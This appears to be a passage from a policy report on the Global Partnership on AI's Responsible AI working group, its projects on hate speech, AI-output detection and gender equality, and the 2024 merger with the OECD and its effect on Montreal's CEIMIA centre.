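The team also worked on the software that platforms use to find harmful posts. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, but companies usually keep the examples and the results secret. The 2021 report cites an estimate in a leaked Facebook document that the company might act on as little as 3–5% of hate speech on its main platform.

A pilot in India tried a more open method. The team studied political hate speech around two elections and proposed training the software on examples labelled by a wider group of people, in a dataset that outsiders could at least partly inspect. Researchers could then see where the labellers disagreed and which kinds of speech the examples left out. The labellers would still disagree, and in an election the choice of labellers could become a political issue. The team published its proposal in December 2023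 and an update in November 2024, both listed in the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI*. The OECD's summary of the work does not report that any platform has adopted the method.

### Detecting AI-generated content

In July 2023 members of the social media team published a paper on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Its title began *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*. Alistair Knott was the first author, and his co-authors included Bengio, Chatila and Stuart Russell. They proposed that developers should have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting a model's output before releasing it to the public. Anyone could then use a free tool to check whether the model had produced a given text or image.

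People can evade detection by rewording a text or editing an image until the tool no longer recognises it. The paper nevertheless describes the requirement as feasible and puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep a searchable record of its output, so that the tool can find close matches even after light editing. This doesn't work for models that people download and run themselves, which makes the proposal much harder to apply to open models.

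The OECD credits the group's 2023 social media work with influencing the EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, but gives no evidence. The closest match in the Act is Article 50, which requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial, as far as technically feasible. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this requirement was to apply from 2 August 2026, though the European Commission later proposed extra time for systems already on the market.

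Given the dates, the group could have had some influence on the Act. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, already required people to disclose deepfakes, but the marking duty for providers was added later in the negotiations, which ended in a political agreement in December 2023. However, the idea was widespread by then. In July 2023, the same month as the paper, seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or similar methods. The Act also omits an important part of the proposal, which would have made a free public detection tool a condition of release. The group may have helped promote the idea, but the timing and the similarity don't show that it changed the text.

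### Gender equality and diversity

The project with Mila on gender equality and diversity began after Bengio's time as co-chair. It started from the premise that AI systems learn from data that reflects existing inequalities and can repeat them in decisions about people's lives. The team reviewed earlier research and initiatives and spoke to people from marginalised groups. More than 200 people from over 50 countries took part in its consultations and related events, according to CEIMIA.

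The final report, published in November 2024, made 14 recommendations. It called on governments to build human rights into AI policy and consider how sexism, racism and other kinds of disadvantage can combine. The team wanted affected groups to influence how AI is designed and governed, since inviting a few of their members to a meeting would change little. A separate guide explained how to introduce the policies in stages and gave examples of laws and other tools governments could use.

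Mila hosted the launch on 26 November 2024, and more than 100 people attended. In its annual report for the year to March 2025, CEIMIA listed the consultations, the two publications and the launch among the project's main results. CEIMIA did not name a government that had adopted any of the 14 recommendations, but the reporting year ended only four months after the launch.

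## What changed when GPAI joined the OECD?

The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members spent that year negotiating a new agreement without success, so they extended the old one to 30 June 2024 and asked a small group of governments to work out what GPAI should become.

### Problems with the first design

Two months after the merger, the American think tank Brookings published the fullest criticism, *A new institution for governing AI* (2024). The complaints concern control, money and GPAI's mission.

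The centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw the working groups and the plenary of experts, so two countries organised all the substantive work. Other members felt that the founders were in control, and neither those members nor the OECD had a clear way to contribute. The Responsible AI group's history partly supports this complaint. Canada and France had picked its first co-chairs, but other members nominated experts and had some say in which projects it chose.

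The national centres also made funding difficult. According to Brookings, governments find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's centre. GPAI had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, and uncertain funding led to frequent staff turnover. Brookings estimated that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Foreign governments could still fund individual projects, as Britain did with the electricity data platform Weave, but project grants don't pay for permanent staff.

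The disagreement about GPAI's mission was probably the most damaging. Many experts thought they had joined to recommend policy. France had encouraged this view in 2019, when it said the new body would propose guidelines for AI. The United States and some large European countries insisted that making policy was a job for government officials, at bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission. They wanted GPAI to supply practical tools for carrying it out. The Responsible AI group did some of both. Its climate project first gave governments 48 recommendations, then worked on self-assessments and data.

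Brookings also attributes the name change from "panel" to "partnership" to the Trump administration, which it says wanted no association with the climate panel. The dates fit this explanation only loosely, since the name changed months before the United States joined.

According to Brookings, this left experts frustrated and led to "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile the OECD's own network of AI experts helped produce a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a project to track AI incidents. The Brookings commentary is favourable to the OECD throughout and doesn't count or assess GPAI's reports.

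CEIMIA's account is much more positive. Its executive director, Sophie Fallaha, attributes the difficulty to technology moving faster than policy, which she says was obvious from the first day. CEIMIA also counts 251 international partners on its projects since 2021, and 229 researchers from 13 low- and middle-income countries. These figures suggest that outsiders could take part in projects, but not that they could help decide what the projects should be. In the year to March 2025, 86% of the projects had a partner from Quebec or elsewhere in Canada. This is unsurprising because Canada and Quebec paid for the centre, but it is also the kind of imbalance that Brookings criticised.

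Both sides could cite GPAI's growth from 15 members to 29, which Brookings called its "most demonstrable success". The governments still supported an independent GPAI at their 2023 summit, where ministers promised to strengthen its "unique and independent identity".

### The agreement of July 2024

The group working on GPAI's future began with 18 members and met five times between January and May 2024. It offered GPAI the option of keeping its structure and finding a secretariat outside the OECD, or forming a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. GPAI's Executive Council chose the joint partnership on 7 March.

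The details took until 26 June to settle, four days before the hosting agreement expired, partly because members wanted more clarity about the role of the expert centres. A concept note set out the final terms (GPAI, 2024), and the ministers announced the partnership in a declaration in New Delhi on 3–4 July (GPAI, 2024).

The integrated partnership started with 44 countries on six continents, according to OECD (2024). They were the OECD's 38 members and six GPAI countries outside it: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* now also lists Malta and Saudi Arabia. All members take part "on equal footing", so India has the same rights in the partnership as France, although only France belongs to the OECD.

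The partnership has three governing bodies:

| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers, with senior representatives of outside groups | Sets the general direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions |
| Plenary | All member governments, with outside groups as observers | Approves the work programme, budget, reports and new members, and meets at least twice a year |
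| Steering Group | Some member governments, outside groups and the three expert centres | Prepares proposals between Plenary meetings, but cannot make decisions |

The Plenary decides by consensus, which changes what experts can publish under GPAI's name. Previously, an expert group wrote a report and GPAI published it with a disclaimer. Now the OECD secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts and takes it to the Steering Group and the Plenary for comment. The secretariat then writes the full document in consultation with the experts, and the Plenary must approve it before it comes out with the GPAI and OECD logos. An approved report has the agreement of every member government, which no report by the Responsible AI group ever had, but one determined government can block a report or have it weakened.

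GPAI now follows the OECD's rules of procedure and budgeting, and most of the secretariat's money comes from the OECD's core AI budget. Members that don't already pay into that budget owe €20,000 a year, compared with the €54,000 that GPAI members had been paying. If all eight countries outside the OECD pay, the fees come to €160,000 a year, a tiny fraction of what Brookings thought a new body would need. The merger therefore dealt with the secretariat's unstable funding by moving nearly all of the cost to the OECD's members, but the centres still depend on money from their own countries.

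GPAI's experts and the OECD's expert network became a single expert community. The OECD's figures for its size range from more than 240 to more than 500 experts. Member governments nominate people to it, and the secretariat can invite others to improve the balance of regions, disciplines and genders. The co-chairs of the experts' working groups can speak for them in the Plenary and the Steering Group but cannot vote.

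### The end of the Responsible AI working group

The merger brought together four GPAI groups and six OECD groups, and the secretariat was to look for gaps and duplication. The OECD groups covered data and privacy, ways of measuring AI, risk and accountability, AI futures, incidents, and computing and climate. Several overlapped with the work of GPAI's Responsible AI group.

The group finished its 2024 programme under GPAI's previous governance. Its six projects covered social media, the environment, gender equality and diversity, the transparency of algorithms in government, scaling responsible AI, and digital systems that give communities more control. Most of the final reports are dated November 2024, four months after the merger. The OECD now keeps them in an archive that has no later reports from the group. It's not clear that anyone formally dissolved the group, but it had no separate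 work programme after 2024.

According to a notice in the archive, GPAI and OECD members did not approve the reports, which should not be taken to reflect their positions. The reports had always been the experts' own advice, so the notice did not lower their status. The notice became more important after the merger because members approve new GPAI reports, and readers could easily confuse these with the archived ones.

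One part of the group's work, its project on scaling responsible AI, clearly continued. It moved to the expert centres, which run it under a new name.

### Policy reports and applied projects

GPAI now does two kinds of work. Member governments agree on policy projects, which the OECD coordinates and publishes under the GPAI name. The centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo run practical projects as GPAI Associated Projects, branded separately so that nobody mistakes them for the governments' agreed position.

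The members have much less control over the associated projects. Experts who want to start one inform the members through the secretariat, and the members have three weeks to comment on the proposal and its use of the brand. The concept note does not require the Plenary to approve the project. The partnership doesn't pay for the project either, so the centres have to find the money. If they want the full GPAI label, they can put a project to the Plenary, but that process takes longer.

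This arrangement addresses the old disagreement about GPAI's mission. Governments make the policy recommendations, and the centres test ideas and build tools. The two roles still overlap, because the centres also write guidance for policymakers and their projects are supposed to inform the members' discussions.

The centres planned nine associated projects for 2026. The OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* describes seven of them:

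- Scaling responsible AI solutions gives mentoring to teams that are developing AI systems.
- The Government Data Sharing Roadmap helps public institutions share data while protecting privacy.
- VIADUCT looks for legal, technical and economic ways to get data holders to share training data with AI developers.
- The AI@Work Labs Network connects laboratories that study how AI is changing employment.
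- The student communities project brings together students on three continents for research and policy exercises.
- Multilingual and multicultural AI, which is new, aims to develop datasets and models that reflect more of the world's languages and cultures.
- Living labs for impact, also new, will collect and test good practices in using and governing AI.

VIADUCT deals with a problem from Bengio's drug discovery project, which had proposed several ways to reward companies for sharing their data. The new project covers AI training in general and is meant to work from specific cases.

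#### The mentoring scheme

The project on scaling responsible AI started in the Responsible AI group, which published a first report on it in December 2023. Many teams have a useful AI system but struggle to expand it without causing new problems. For example, a start-up might have trained a tool to read chest X-rays at two hospitals and now want to sell it in another country, where the patients and X-ray machines may be different and the privacy rules may be stricter. A mentor could help the team work out where the tool might fail, test it on local data and decide who should check its results.

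Teams apply to join, and experts advise those selected on how to put responsible AI principles into practice in their own systems. The scheme opened applications for its third international group of teams and mentors in 2025, and its work was to continue in 2026. CEIMIA calls the scheme a cornerstone of its work and has also run an African part of it. The scheme is a good example of the practical help that governments had wanted from GPAI. In their general descriptions of the scheme, CEIMIA and the OECD do not report whether the teams changed their systems or whether the changes reduced harm, which one would need to know to judge its effect.

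#### Meetings in New Delhi and Brazil

GPAI held a summit in Belgrade in late 2024. In February 2026 its Council met in New Delhi in a side meeting at the India AI Impact Summit. This was convenient, since many ministers were already there and the host normally pays for a Council meeting. It also suggests that GPAI had become a smaller part of international AI diplomacy than its founders had hoped.

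The centres hold their own yearly workshop to find ideas for associated projects. The fourth took place in Brazil on 19 and 20 May 2026, at the invitation of the country's science ministry. CEIMIA was the lead organiser, with the Paris and Tokyo centres. According to CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), 75 experts and government representatives came from over fifteen countries. They discussed AI literacy, international cooperation, control over data, and cultural and linguistic diversity in AI models.

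The centres also take part in GPAI's formal meetings. *CEIMIA in Action* (Le Peuch, 2026) reports that they presented their results at the November 2025 Plenary and continued work on the plan for 2027. The themes included AI agents, computing power and ways to measure AI.

### CEIMIA's funding and position in 2026

It is unclear whether Ottawa and Quebec renewed CEIMIA's funding after the first five years. According to the Government of Canada's register entry, the six-month extension of the federal agreement, to September 2025, added no money. A renewal could be a separate agreement, perhaps with CEIMIA directly, which the entry would not show. The OECD describes all three centres as having national funding and support in its account of their 2026 projects, but gives no amounts.

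The federal agreement averaged about C$1.7 million a year over the whole period. CEIMIA wanted to depend less on such support, and its 2025–26 plan included finding more varied sources of income. It has had some success. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, supported a project on making different countries' AI rules and technical standards work together, and CEIMIA launched the report from the project's first phase in November 2025. Project funding is less secure than a five-year operating grant, and a centre that depends on it has to choose work that funders want.

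The federal government now seems to have other priorities. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which it released in June 2026, doesn't name CEIMIA and mentions GPAI only once, citing its formation as an example of Canada's past leadership. For new international work, the strategy emphasises an alliance on sovereign technology that Canada and Germany launched in February 2026. It also promises C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute and C$130 million for commercialisation programmes at Mila and the other national AI institutes. It profiles Bengio's LawZero, which started at Mila, as one of two Canadian organisations at the frontier of AI.

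CEIMIA had said in May that it intended to align its work with the strategy. When it came out, CEIMIA (2026) welcomed it and offered to help the government implement it, but did not mention any funding. A strategy doesn't have to list every organisation the government supports, so the omission doesn't prove that Ottawa has stopped funding the centre, but it does make it harder to argue that CEIMIA is still central to Canada's plans.

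CEIMIA remained active, including on work in Canada. In August 2026 four major Quebec political parties endorsed a code of conduct for using AI in politics, which CEIMIA had produced with the Montreal research consortium IVADO (IVADO, 2026). In November CEIMIA, IVADO and the research network Future Earth Canada proposed 48 good practices for buying AI responsibly (IVADO, 2026).

### What Montreal gained and lost

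Montreal lost much of its influence over GPAI. Its centre, CEIMIA, had supported two of the four expert groups, which could publish under the GPAI name without governments' approval. CEIMIA is now one of three centres, with a seat on a Steering Group that makes no decisions and observer status in the Plenary. Canada still has a say in the Plenary, as every member does.

In return, the centre got a clearer job and access to more governments. It also kept much of the freedom that the old expert groups had. For example, it could publish, as an associated project, another proposal for testing social media algorithms without the agreement of 46 countries and the European Union, though the proposal would have less authority than a GPAI report.

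Keeping the old arrangement was not really an option in 2024, because the members had already failed to renew it. The alternative to the merger was to keep the same structure and find a new host and funding for the secretariat. That might have preserved Montreal's formal role, but it would have left the complaints about control and mission unresolved. The merger was probably better for GPAI as a whole, but its benefit to Montreal is less certain, because Canada has less reason to pay for a centre that no longer helps run GPAI's main programme.
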